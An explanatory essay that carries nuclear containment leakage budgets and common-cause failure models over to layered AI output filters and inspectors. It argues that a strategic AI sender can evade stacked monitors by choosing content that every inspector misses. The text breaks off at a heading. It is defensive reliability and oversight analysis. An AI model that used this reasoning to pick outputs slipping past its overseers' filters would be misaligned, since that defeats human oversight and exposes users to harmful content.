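# Why reliability models built on independent barriers fail when an AI chooses what leaks

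## How does a nuclear plant budget leakage through its containment?

Defence in depth is the practice of putting several barriers between a hazard and the people it could hurt, so that no single failure causes harm. Nuclear power plants are the best-known case. Their designers accept that no barrier is perfect, so they set a leakage budget, which limits how much may leak, or how probable a leak may be, in a given time. They also estimate how often each barrier fails and combine the estimates into a figure for the whole plant. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems similarly use filters and reviewers as barriers, to let useful answers out and keep harmful ones in. But the nuclear calculation depends on the fact that radioactive gas does not choose its path, so it may not work for an AI, which may choose what it sends out.

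### Four barriers, and the holes in the last one

The ceramic fuel pellets in a reactor are the first barrier, because they retain most of the radioactive material that fission produces. Metal tubes called cladding enclose the pellets. The tubes stand in cooling water inside a steel vessel and its pipework, which together form the coolant boundary. The containment, an airtight building of steel and concrete, surrounds all of this. A meltdown destroys the pellets and the cladding, and it often begins with a break in the coolant boundary, so the containment may be the only barrier left.

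A containment would be safest with no openings, but the plant needs them to produce electricity. Water has to go in, heat has to come out, and the plant needs cables, instrument lines, ventilation and doors for its staff. Each of these passes through a penetration, an opening deliberately made in a barrier so that the system can be useful. *Regulatory Effectiveness Assessment of Option B of Appendix J* (Kauffman, 2002), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives typical counts of about 90 penetrations for a pressurised-water reactor and about 175 for a boiling-water reactor, which sends steam from the core straight to the turbine. Seals close the gaps around cables and doors, and isolation valves shut the pipes when an accident begins, but all of them leak a little.

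### From a dose limit to a leakage rate

A plant's licence sets a maximum allowable leakage rate, La, for the containment at the peak pressure calculated for the design basis accident, the accident the plant must be able to withstand. The NRC's *Appendix J to Part 50*, the American rule on leak testing, defines a leakage rate as the percentage of the containment's air, by weight, that escapes in 24 hours.

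Analysts calculate La by working backwards from the radiation dose allowed for a person outside the plant. *Performance-Based Containment Leak-Test Program*, a 1995 NRC study by Dey, Skoblar and colleagues, describes the steps under the rules at the time. The analyst assumes a major accident in which much of the core melts and releases fission products into the containment air, then accounts for the local weather and the distances around the site. In the first two hours, a person at the edge of the exclusion area, the zone immediately around the reactor, must receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body and no more than 300 rem to the thyroid from radioactive iodine. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose equal to one hundredth of a sievert.) The same limits apply to someone who stays at the outer edge of a larger ring, the low population zone, until the whole radioactive cloud has passed.

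In simplified form the calculation is

dose = A × L × t × k

where A is the radioactivity in the containment air, L the fraction of that air leaking out per day, t the exposure time in days, and k the dose that one unit of released radioactivity delivers at that distance in that weather. The analyst fixes A, t and k by assumption, sets the dose to 25 rem and solves for L. If a trial value of 0.1 percent per day gives, say, 10 rem at the boundary, then 0.25 percent per day gives 25 rem, and the site can tolerate no more than that. The thyroid limit yields a second value of L, and the lowest value wins.

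In practice, the licence sets a stricter leakage limit than the dose limits require. Typical values are 0.1 percent of the containment air per day for pressurised-water reactors and 1 percent for boiling-water reactors. At 0.1 percent per day, less than a ten-thousandth of the air escapes in the two hours used to calculate the dose at the inner boundary.

### Testing the building

Plants use three types of test to check leakage against this limit. In a Type A test, a crew shuts the reactor down, closes the valves, pumps air into the whole containment and waits about four hours for conditions to settle. It then measures how much air escapes. The leakage at full accident pressure must be below 0.75 La, which leaves a quarter of the budget as margin. Type B tests pressurise the airlocks and individual penetrations that rely on seals, gaskets or bellows. Type C tests do the same for isolation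 valves. The combined leakage from Type B and Type C tests must be less than 0.60 La.

The NRC also restricts what the crew may do before a Type A test. The valves have to close by normal operation, with no extra tightening, and nobody may make repairs between the start of the pre-test inspection and the test. The purpose is to measure leakage with the building in the condition it would have been in at the start of an accident.

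Kauffman reported an estimate that a Type A test costs $1.89 million, mostly because the plant sells no power for several days while no other work can go on inside the containment. The original 1973 rule required three tests in ten years. In 1995 the NRC added Option B, which let containments with a good record go ten years between tests. According to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), many operators began requesting one-time extensions to 15 years around 2001. Butler (2007), writing for the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, then submitted a guideline that made 15 years a standing option if the containment had passed two consecutive tests and the operator did supplementary inspections and a plant-specific risk assessment.

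Option A, the prescriptive version, still exists. The Federal Register's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers Code Cases and Update Frequency; Correction* (2024) now ties Option A's three tests to each of the plant's inspection intervals instead of a ten-year service period. More may change soon, because the NRC proposed a 553-page rewrite of its licensing rules on July 1, 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the rewrite covers the parts containing Appendix J and the siting criteria.

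Local tests catch nearly all leaks, which eased the NRC's concern about running fewer Type A tests. Kauffman cited a 1988 NRC study in which local tests accounted for 99 percent of detected leakage events. According to the review, a degraded containment will probably go unnoticed for longer with fewer Type A tests, and the plant has to rely on visual inspection in the meantime. The review also states that its conclusion about safety rests on risk models and on very limited failure data since the change.

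### Why a leakier wall barely changes the risk

Using risk models, Dey and colleagues concluded that the NRC could raise the allowable leakage rate by one or two orders of magnitude with no significant effect on the public's risk. Their main measure was the expected population dose, which is the dose from possible accidents, summed over everyone in the entire region around the plant and weighted by each accident's yearly probability. They calculated it for five American plants, starting from an assumed leakage rate of 0.5 or 1 percent per day.

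| Plant | Expected population dose (person-rem per year) | Change if leakage is 10 times higher | Change if leakage is 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | 31 | about +1% | +56% |
| Peach Bottom | 28 | barely perceptible | under +1% |
| Sequoyah | 80 | under +1% | +8% |
| Grand Gulf | 5.7 | under +1% | about +3% |
| Zion | 136 | about +3% | about +250% |

Surry and Zion get noticeably worse in the last column, which seems to conflict with the "two orders of magnitude" claim. This is partly a matter of the starting point. Surry's design leakage rate is 0.1 percent per day, but the analysts had already assumed 1 percent, so a hundredfold rise from the design rate reaches only 10 percent per day, where the dose is up by about 1 percent. The figures at the high end are also uncertain, because the team calculated points for no leakage, normal leakage and one large leak, then read the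 values in between off a fitted curve. Even so, the individual risk of fatal cancer stayed well below the NRC's safety goal across the whole range at all five plants. That goal caps the added risk at a thousandth of the cancer risk from all other causes.

The risk barely changes with the leak rate because most of it doesn't come from small leaks. At Surry, normal leakage from an intact containment supplied about 0.05 percent of the expected dose, so ten times as much leakage would still supply only about half a percent. Almost all the rest came from accidents in which the containment breaks or the radioactivity bypasses it, for instance through a ruptured steam generator tube. Sealing the containment more tightly would not stop a bypass release.

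This also explains the differences between plants. Surry's containment survives in 81 percent of the modelled core melts, so leakage is more likely to matter there than at Peach Bottom or Grand Gulf, whose containments fail more often. Low sensitivity to leakage partly reflects a containment that may fail in an accident, which makes it a somewhat questionable reason to relax a leakage limit.

In 1979, staff at one American unit discovered that two three-inch exhaust valves had been open for about a year and a half while the reactor ran. At Surry, a single opening 3.6 inches wide would leak about 200 percent of the containment's volume per day, or 2,000 times the design rate. An opening like that matters far more than the difference between leaking 0.1 and 0.2 percent per day.

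### Multiplying down an event tree

These results come from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates the frequency of accidents by combining the failure probabilities of parts. Analysts use two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as "no cooling water", and works down to the broken pumps and switches that could cause it. An event tree starts from something going wrong and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of the outcome at its end. PRA has mostly played a supporting role under the older American licensing rules, but Campbell (2026) notes in *Navigating Nuclear* that it is central to Part 53, the alternative licensing route that the NRC approved in March 2026.

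*Feasibility Study on Risk-Informed Reactor Containment Vessels Test Interval Extension in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024) examined what would happen if Japanese plants also moved to 15 years between Type A tests. It took the frequency of core damage as 3 in a million per year. The probability that the containment already has an unnoticed leak was harder to estimate, because 376 Type A tests at 34 plants had found no leaks, and that does not prove the probability is zero. Takahashi used a standard statistical convention, the Jeffreys prior, which in this case amounts to counting half a leak in 377 tests, or 0.00133.

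A leak that starts at a random time between tests stays hidden for half the test interval on average, so the probability that the containment is leaking when an accident happens grows in proportion to the interval. Lengthening the interval from four years to fifteen raises that probability from 0.00133 to 0.00497.

The tree below uses the fifteen-year figure. The pipe break and the cooling failure are invented, with values chosen so that their product equals Takahashi's core damage frequency.

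| Pipe breaks (per year) | Emergency cooling | Containment | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | works (0.997) | not needed | 9.97 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.001 | fails (0.003) | tight (0.99503) | 2.99 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.001 | fails (0.003) | already leaking (0.00497) | 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ |

The bottom row gives the frequency of a melted core inside a leaking building, about once in 67 million years. With tests every four years, the frequency would be 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The longer interval therefore adds about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per year, and Takahashi judged anything below 10⁻⁷ to be small.

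The multiplication in the last step assumes that a leak is no more likely just after the core has melted than on an ordinary day. An earthquake that breaks the pipe and cracks the wall would violate this assumption, so analysts have to add such common-cause failures separately.

### What the budget relies on

Several facts about reactors hold this method up, and it is easy to overlook them because they are so ordinary.

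At low leakage rates, doubling the leak roughly doubles the dose, so a single percentage can serve as a measure of safety. This proportionality breaks down at high rates. When Dey and colleagues compared Surry's normal leakage with a leak about 280 times as fast, the release of inert gases such as xenon rose 40-fold, but the release of iodine rose nearly 700-fold, because a fast leak carries iodine out before it can settle or water sprays can catch it. Still, a larger hole is worse than a smaller one, analysts can calculate by how much, and no tiny leak does as much damage as a burst containment.

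An upcoming test also does not change how much a valve leaks, because gas flows from high pressure to low through whatever hole exists. Dey and colleagues found, however, that a valve that had failed was likely to fail again within two operating cycles, after which it returned to a random failure rate that nobody could predict from its size or type. This is why Option B requires consecutive passes before a plant can extend the interval between tests.

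Finally, the test resembles the accident. Crews test at the calculated accident pressure, drain and vent the systems that an accident would open, and apply pressure to each valve from the same side as an accident would. (Option A also permits Type A tests at reduced pressure, with a correspondingly adjusted limit.) The crew uses clean air, while a real accident would bring hot steam and radioactive particles, but these differences stay the same from one test to the next, and engineers can study them. The tests don't account for a saboteur who opens a valve on purpose. Plants deal with sabotage and theft under separate security rules.

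### The same terms for an AI

The same terms apply fairly well to AI. The barriers include filters on the AI's answers, limits on its network access, and inspectors, which are people, rules or other models that examine an output and may block it. The penetrations are the AI's output channels, which carry the text it writes to users, the code it hands to programmers, and the commands it sends to other software. A leak is content that passes the barriers against the operator's intention, such as working instructions for a weapon inside an answer to a chemistry question.

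An AI with no outputs could not leak anything, but it would also be useless, so some penetration has to stay open. This leaves the AI operator worse off than the plant operator, because an AI's useful and harmful outputs leave through the same opening in the same form, and inspectors have to read them to tell them apart. A reactor's product leaves as electricity, so in an emergency the isolation valves can shut without anyone having to distinguish it from radioactive iodine.

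## When may the failure probabilities of barriers be multiplied?

Descriptions of nuclear PRA often give the impression that analysts assume their barriers fail independently and then multiply. Independence is the property that one barrier's failure leaves the failure probability of another unchanged, and nuclear analysts know that it rarely holds exactly. They rely on a rule that is always true:

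P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

The last factor is the hard one to estimate. Replacing it with B's ordinary failure rate, measured when nothing else was broken, gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. PRA therefore needs ways to estimate how much the two numbers differ.

### Shared causes and the beta factor

The probability that several barriers all fail usually differs from the product of their individual failure probabilities because of common-cause failures, in which several barriers fail from one shared cause. A technician might fit the wrong gasket to both valves in a pair, or an overheated room might ruin the electronics of two pumps. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the nuclear industry's first guidance on modelling such failures to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Analysts now look for groups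 of components with the same mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers such groups especially likely to fail together. The NRC says that when it assesses the risk from a mistake in running a plant, the increased potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of that risk.

The simplest correction is the beta factor, β. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, defines it as the probability that when one channel of a system fails, a common cause has disabled the others too. Suppose two barriers each fail once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the barrier has to work, and a tenth of those failures are shared. The shared failures defeat both barriers once in 10,000 demands. The remaining failures are independent and coincide less than once in a million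 demands. With p for the failure probability of one barrier,

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.0001

Plain multiplication would have given one in a million, which is too low by a factor of about 100. The error grows with each added barrier.

| Barriers, each failing once in 1,000 demands | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
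| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

In the right-hand column, the third barrier adds almost no protection, partly because the beta-factor model assumes that every shared cause disables every barrier. More detailed models estimate separately how often a cause disables two, three or more components of a group. Idaho National Laboratory produces the American estimates for the NRC. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) uses failure data through 2020.

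A β of 0.1 is not especially pessimistic. Littlewood cites a 1981 study by Bourne, Edwards and colleagues, who had some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. They considered a three-channel system that works as long as two channels do and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Each channel could fail 18 times in 1,000 demands if the channels failed independently, but only 5 times if realistic common causes of failure are included.

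Littlewood also doubted that β stays the same when components improve. If engineers made each barrier in the example ten times as reliable, and β stayed at 0.1, joint failures would become ten times rarer. But the improvement might remove only the individual faults and leave the shared ones in place. β would then rise to 1, and joint failures would stay at about one in 10,000. He found little hard evidence on which of these outcomes is closer to the truth.

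### When one event defeats several barriers

In some accidents, a single break opens two barriers. In the steam generators of a pressurised-water reactor, hot water from the core flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water on the other side into steam, which drives the turbine. The tube walls are part of the coolant boundary. They are also part of the containment barrier, because the steam lines lead out of the building. If a tube ruptures, reactor water enters the steam side and can escape through relief valves outside the containment. If the core then melts, radioactive material can bypass the containment by the same route.

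Bypass can also happen where closed valves separate a high-pressure coolant pipe from weaker piping outside the containment. If the valves fail, the pressure may burst the weaker pipe. The reactor then loses water outside the containment, where the emergency pumps cannot collect it and return it to the core. So this break damages the coolant boundary, bypasses the containment and impairs the emergency cooling.

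In the previous section's event tree, the probability that the containment was already leaking when the core melted was about 0.005. When an accident starts with a pipe bursting outside the containment building, that probability is close to 1, so analysts put these accidents on separate branches.

Shared causes can also come from outside the plant. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake disconnected the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the electricity grid, and its emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the generators, the switchgear and many of the batteries. Only one generator, an air-cooled one at unit 6, kept supplying power. Three reactors lost cooling, their cores melted, and their containments overheated and leaked.

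Suppose an analyst had given each of a dozen generators a one-in-100 chance of failing and multiplied the probabilities. The result, 10⁻²⁴, would have been meaningless, because the chance of losing nearly all of them was roughly the chance of a wave high enough to flood them. The correct treatment is to enter the flood in the event tree as a starting event with its own frequency, then work out which equipment would survive it. This only works for hazards somebody has thought of, and the historical record may be too short to give a good frequency for a very rare flood.

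### Programs written apart that fail together

Engineers can put a wall between two pumps and power them from different supplies, but neither measure protects against a design fault that both pumps share. Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so an input that makes one copy fail will make the other fail too. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification to try to avoid this problem. The programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output.

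Reliability would also be much easier to demonstrate if the programs failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the amount of testing a single program needs. For 99 percent confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, it has to handle about 4,600 test demands without a failure. For once in 10,000 it needs about 46,000, which the builders of the software protection system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor completed. For once in a million it would need about 4.6 million. Testing two programs to one in 1,000 each and multiplying the probabilities would require far fewer tests. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, argued that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at such extreme levels of reliability.

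Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumption on programs that failed often enough for the failures to be counted. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The tests were different for each program because a common set might have filtered out shared faults.

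In 1984 the researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

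The students at the two universities made some of the same mistakes. One program from Virginia failed on 2,297 inputs and one from Irvine failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on about two inputs, but they did so on 325. In one shared mistake, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of the same inputs.

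About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were harder, or that ordinary testing catches unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

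Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They used the original specification and varied the agent, the underlying language model and the programming language. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 joint failures would be expected in a million inputs, but there were 429.

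Using different programming languages did not prevent the shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the faulty programs had trouble finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

Voting still helped in both experiments, because a majority vote removes mistakes that only one program makes, though it can't remove mistakes that most of the voters share. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs from the original experiment were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were worse than some single programs. With the coding agents, the average fell from 387 failures per million inputs for one program to 131 for three. But more than half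 of that 387 comes from one very bad program with 10,469 failures, which any two sound programs can outvote. At the 95th percentile, voting reduced failures only from 429 to 419.

### The covariance identity

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) uses a short calculation to show how much shared mistakes matter in intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for attacks. The same calculation applies to any two inspectors, A and B, that examine the same harmful items.

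Let θA(x) be the probability that A misses a particular item x, and let P(x) be the share of harmful items that are of this exact kind. A's average miss rate is then

QA = Σ P(x) θA(x)

where Σ means adding up over all items, and QB is the same sum for B. Now make a generous assumption, that for any one item A's miss has no effect on B's. The chance that both miss x is then θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging this over all the items gives the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful items that both inspectors let through:

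joint miss rate = Σ P(x) θA(x) θB(x)

The covariance of θA and θB is the average of (θA − QA) × (θB − QB). Multiplying out the brackets and averaging each term leaves the joint miss rate minus QA × QB. Rearranging gives

joint miss rate = QA·QB + cov(θA, θB)

Plain multiplication gives QA·QB, and the covariance is the error in that answer. The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same items. The following invented example has two equally common kinds of harmful item, and each inspector misses 10 percent of items on average.

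| Pair of inspectors | A misses (kind 1, kind 2) | B misses (kind 1, kind 2) | Covariance | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness | 1%, 19% | 1%, 19% | +0.0081 | 1.81% |
| B has no weak spot | 1%, 19% | 10%, 10% | 0 | 1.00% |
| Opposite weaknesses | 1%, 19% | 19%, 1% | −0.0081 | 0.19% |

Multiplying the average miss rates gives a joint miss rate of 1 percent for all three pairs, but the pair with the same weakness misses more than nine times as often as the pair with opposite weaknesses. Detecting this difference requires testing the inspectors together, or at least testing each one separately on each kind of item.

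### Why the covariance is usually positive

Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 why even perfectly isolated teams should expect a positive covariance. Littlewood and colleagues set out their model, in which writing a program amounts to drawing one at random from all the programs that a team might have produced. θ(x) is then the proportion of those programs that fail on input x, or in other words the difficulty of x. Two teams that work in the same way face the same difficulties, so θA and θB are the same function. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, which can't be negative:

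joint failure rate = Q² + var(θ)

The programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which is very unlikely for any real problem.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with programs that can receive five inputs. One input makes up 99 percent of the demands and never causes a failure. The other four are rare, and a randomly chosen program fails on them with probabilities ranging from 0.1 to 0.7. Overall, such a program fails on 0.58 percent of demands. Multiplying this probability by itself gives a joint failure rate for two programs of about once in 30,000 demands, but the actual rate is about once in 270. If one program has failed, the input must be one of the four difficult ones, and the other program then fails with a probability of 0.64.

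The same reasoning applies to hardware. Littlewood describes a model by Hughes in which identical pumps face conditions that are sometimes mild and sometimes stressful. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, every pump fails in 10 percent of conditions and none fails in the rest. A second pump is then useless, because both fail together 10 percent of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail only 1 percent of the time.

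### Designing for different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods, for example in different languages or with different kinds of testing. θA and θB can then differ, and the covariance can be zero or negative. If programs written by one method tend to fail on inputs that programs written by the other handle correctly, both fail together less often than independence predicts.

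Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation for Knight and Leveson's programs. They found a negative one in data from another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues called that case rather contrived and saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Diversity also has drawbacks. If the second method is much worse than the first, the pair may fail more often than two programs written by the better method. Airbus used diverse software on several of its aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Keeping the versions separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that Boeing relied on to catch errors in the requirements.

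Inspectors offer a better chance of planning for opposite weaknesses, because designers can often see which clues each inspector uses. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring the miss rates separately for each class of attack, and they give an upper limit for the result:

joint miss rate ≤ Σ P(class) × (the lower of the two miss rates for that class)

The share of a class that both inspectors miss can't exceed the share that the better one misses, so this limit holds even if their failures within a class are closely linked. For the pair with opposite weaknesses in the table, the limit is 1 percent, whereas the overall averages alone would guarantee only 10 percent. For the pair with the same weakness, the limit stays at 10 percent because both inspectors are weak on items of kind 2.

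### Averages need a stable population

The beta factor, the average miss rates and the covariance are averages over some population of causes or inputs, so they predict future failures only if those failures come from a similar population. For its 2020 estimates, Idaho National Laboratory used the most recent 15 years of common-cause data, a period recent enough to reflect how plants now perform and long enough to include enough failures. A plant that changes its equipment or maintenance may need new estimates, but publishing data on past failures does not make its valves fail in new ways.

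Software has to be tested on inputs that occur in the same proportions as in real use. Littlewood and colleagues warn that the usual prediction methods cannot use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. Knight and Leveson's 1,255 joint failures came from radar echoes generated randomly in one particular way, and a different mix of inputs would have given a different count for the same 27 programs. Inspectors' miss rates depend on P(x) in the same way, and for intrusion detectors the mix of attacks is, in Littlewood and Strigini's words, "under the control of attackers".

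## What changes when the sender chooses what the leak carries?

Reliability engineers plan for equipment that fails by accident, while security engineers plan for somebody who picks the failure. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, compared the first job to programming Murphy's computer, which makes ordinary mistakes, and the second to programming Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Satan's computer stood for a network under an opponent's control, where even protocols of two to five messages contained flaws that nobody noticed for over a decade. Schneier, in his 2001 foreword to *Security Engineering*, added that such an opponent causes the worst failure again and again.

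Radioactive gas, like a fault in Murphy's computer, is a passive leak, meaning that its content and path do not depend on what the barriers would catch. An AI may be a strategic sender, which chooses content or a path because it expects that choice to get past the barriers. Joint miss rates measured perfectly for passive leaks can still be badly wrong for a strategic sender.

### From an average to a maximum

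For a passive leak, the previous section's formula applies, with P(x) for item x's share of the harmful content and θ(x) for an inspector's chance of missing it:

joint miss rate = Σ P(x) θA(x) θB(x)

This is an average weighted by how common each item is. P(x) comes from whatever process produces the harmful items, and that process does not depend on the inspectors.

A strategic sender replaces P(x) with a distribution of its own, S(x). The formula still holds with S(x) in place of P(x), so the joint miss rate is still an average of the products θA(x)θB(x). An average can't be larger than the largest number in it. The sender reaches that limit by setting S(x) to 1 for the item with the largest product and to 0 for everything else:

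highest joint miss rate = max over x of θA(x) θB(x)

The result no longer depends on P(x). An item that makes up a millionth of past traffic adds almost nothing to the average, but it can set the maximum, and so can an item that has never occurred before.

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, took this step for image classifiers. Suppose a classifier gets 2 percent of ordinary photographs wrong and always gives the same answer to the same photograph. An attacker allowed 10,000 submissions tries ordinary photographs until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes 50 attempts on average, and then submits that photograph every time. The error rate rises to 99.51 percent, although the classifier has not changed. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, called this the test set attack. Every defence they surveyed was open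 to it, because each one made some errors on ordinary test images.

Goodfellow also noticed that many security tests measure something between the average and the maximum error. Researchers drew photographs at random, looked for the most damaging small change to each, and reported the average error. The simulated attacker could choose the change but not the photograph. A test of AI filters would have the same gap if testers drew harmful requests at random and disguised each one as well as they could, because a real sender can also pick the request that is easiest to disguise.

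A similar problem affects program speed. A hash table spreads its entries over many slots, so looking one up is fast on average. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, computed entries that defeat the spreading and force the program to search a long list. They sent such input to Bro, an intrusion detector, at less than the speed of a dial-up modem. After six minutes, Bro was dropping as much as 71 percent of its traffic.

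### A hundred kinds of content

Suppose harmful content comes in 100 equally common kinds. Inspector A always misses kinds 1 to 10, Inspector B always misses kinds 10 to 19, and each always catches the rest.

| Kinds | Share of harmful content | Inspector A | Inspector B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 9% | misses | catches | blocked |
| 10 | 1% | misses | misses | gets out |
| 11–19 | 9% | catches | misses | blocked |
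| 20–100 | 81% | catches | catches | blocked |

Each inspector misses 10 kinds out of 100, so QA and QB are both 0.1. Only kind 10 gets past both, so the joint miss rate is 0.01. The covariance is therefore zero:

cov(θA, θB) = 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0

A's and B's misses are exactly independent, because B misses one of the ten kinds that A misses, and that 10 percent is also B's overall miss rate. Knowing that A has missed an item therefore doesn't help an analyst predict whether B will miss it.

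An operator could confirm all this by experiment. In a test with 10,000 randomly drawn harmful items, A and B would each miss about 1,000, and both would miss the same 100 or so, as expected from multiplying their miss rates. Further testing would only make the operator more confident. If 1,000 harmful items a year then arrived from the same population, about 10 would get out.

Now suppose a strategic sender produces the 1,000 items and has learned about kind 10, either from knowledge of the inspectors or by trial and error. It sends only kind 10, and all 1,000 items get out. Neither inspector has become worse, and no shared cause has disabled both. The operator's measurement is still correct for the test population, but the sender's items are not a random sample of it.

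Multiplication still works if the operator uses the miss rates for the kind the sender chooses. A and B each miss kind 10 with probability 1, so the probability that both miss it is 1 × 1 = 1. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 is a mistake because those averages describe a randomly chosen kind.

The jointly missed set is the set of content kinds that every inspector in a stack would let through. Here it contains only kind 10. If each inspector always gives the same verdict on the same kind, a well-informed sender succeeds whenever this set contains anything. The set's share of past content matters only for passive leaks.

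### Selection and correlation

Correlation describes whether inspectors tend to miss the same items in a given mix of content. Selection is the sender's choice of that mix. Correlation and selection can vary separately, as the following pairs of inspectors show.

| A misses | B misses | Covariance | Joint miss rate, passive leak | Joint miss rate, strategic sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kinds 1–10 | kinds 1–10 | +0.09 | 10% | 100% |
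| kinds 1–10 | kinds 10–19 | 0 | 1% | 100% |
| kinds 1–20 | kinds 20–39 | −0.03 | 1% | 100% |
| kinds 1–20, half the time | kinds 1–20, half the time | +0.04 | 5% | 25% |
| kinds 1–10 | kinds 11–20 | −0.01 | 0% | 0% |

In the first three rows the covariance goes from positive to negative, but the sender passes every time. The third pair has a joint miss rate of 1 percent on passive leaks, better than the 4 percent that independence predicts. Designers of diverse software hope for this result, but the pair gives no protection against a sender who knows about kind 20.

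The fourth pair has the opposite pattern. Both inspectors are weak on the same kinds, so passive leaks get through five times as often as with the independent pair in the second row. But a strategic sender gets through only a quarter of the time, because neither inspector is certain to miss anything. The table assumes that their lapses on any one item are independent. An operator who chose between these two pairs by covariance would pick the one that a strategic sender always gets past.

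*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) lists which sets of monitors can fail together instead of assigning probabilities to their failures, because an attacker who chooses the input also chooses which monitors fail.

### Why a common-cause correction does not repair the estimate

Papers on layered AI defences often start from the product rule and then correct it for dependence. Dung and Mai (2025) show the rule's appeal in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safety techniques each failed independently with probability 0.1, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the layers' miss rates and recommends a correction where independence fails. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, includes a correction that is small when the layers examine different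 features of the input.

*SAGE* (2026), a proposed set of guardrails for generative AI, has a particularly clear version. It assumes that some shared problem degrades all the layers at once with a probability of at most γ, and that the layers otherwise fail independently, with miss rates of at most ε1, ε2 and so on. Then

P(all layers miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε1 × ε2 × …

As in the beta-factor model, shared failures set a floor, here γ, that extra layers can't lower. But engineers have to estimate γ from tests, and in tests of the 100 kinds they would find no more joint misses than they'd expect from independent layers. A γ of 0 fits the data exactly, so the corrected limit is still 1 percent.

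Engineers who already knew about kind 10 could define the shared problem as the arrival of a kind 10 item. The inequality would still hold, but γ would be the probability that the next item is of kind 10. That probability was 0.01 in the tests, but the sender can raise it to 1.

The beta factor has a similar limitation. In the worst case, β = 1, the two inspectors share every failure and together miss 10 percent of items, the same as one inspector alone. No value of β gives a higher joint miss rate, because the model starts from one inspector's average miss rate. The sender has already raised each inspector's own miss rate to 100 percent.

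All these corrections adjust how a joint average is calculated from separate averages. An operator who has measured the joint miss rate directly does not need them, but that rate is still only an average over past content.

Measuring miss rates by class of content, as Littlewood and Strigini recommend, gets closer to the maximum. Suppose the operator groups the 100 kinds into ten classes of ten. In the first class, kinds 1 to 10, A misses everything and B misses one item in ten, so together they miss at most 10 percent of the class. In every other class, at least one inspector catches everything. A sender who could pick a class but not a kind within it would pass at most 10 percent of the time, but one who can pick kind 10 passes every time. The classes have to be as fine as the sender's choices, which are very fine when the sender writes text. This matters for any limit based on the worst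 class instead of the average.

### What a third inspector adds

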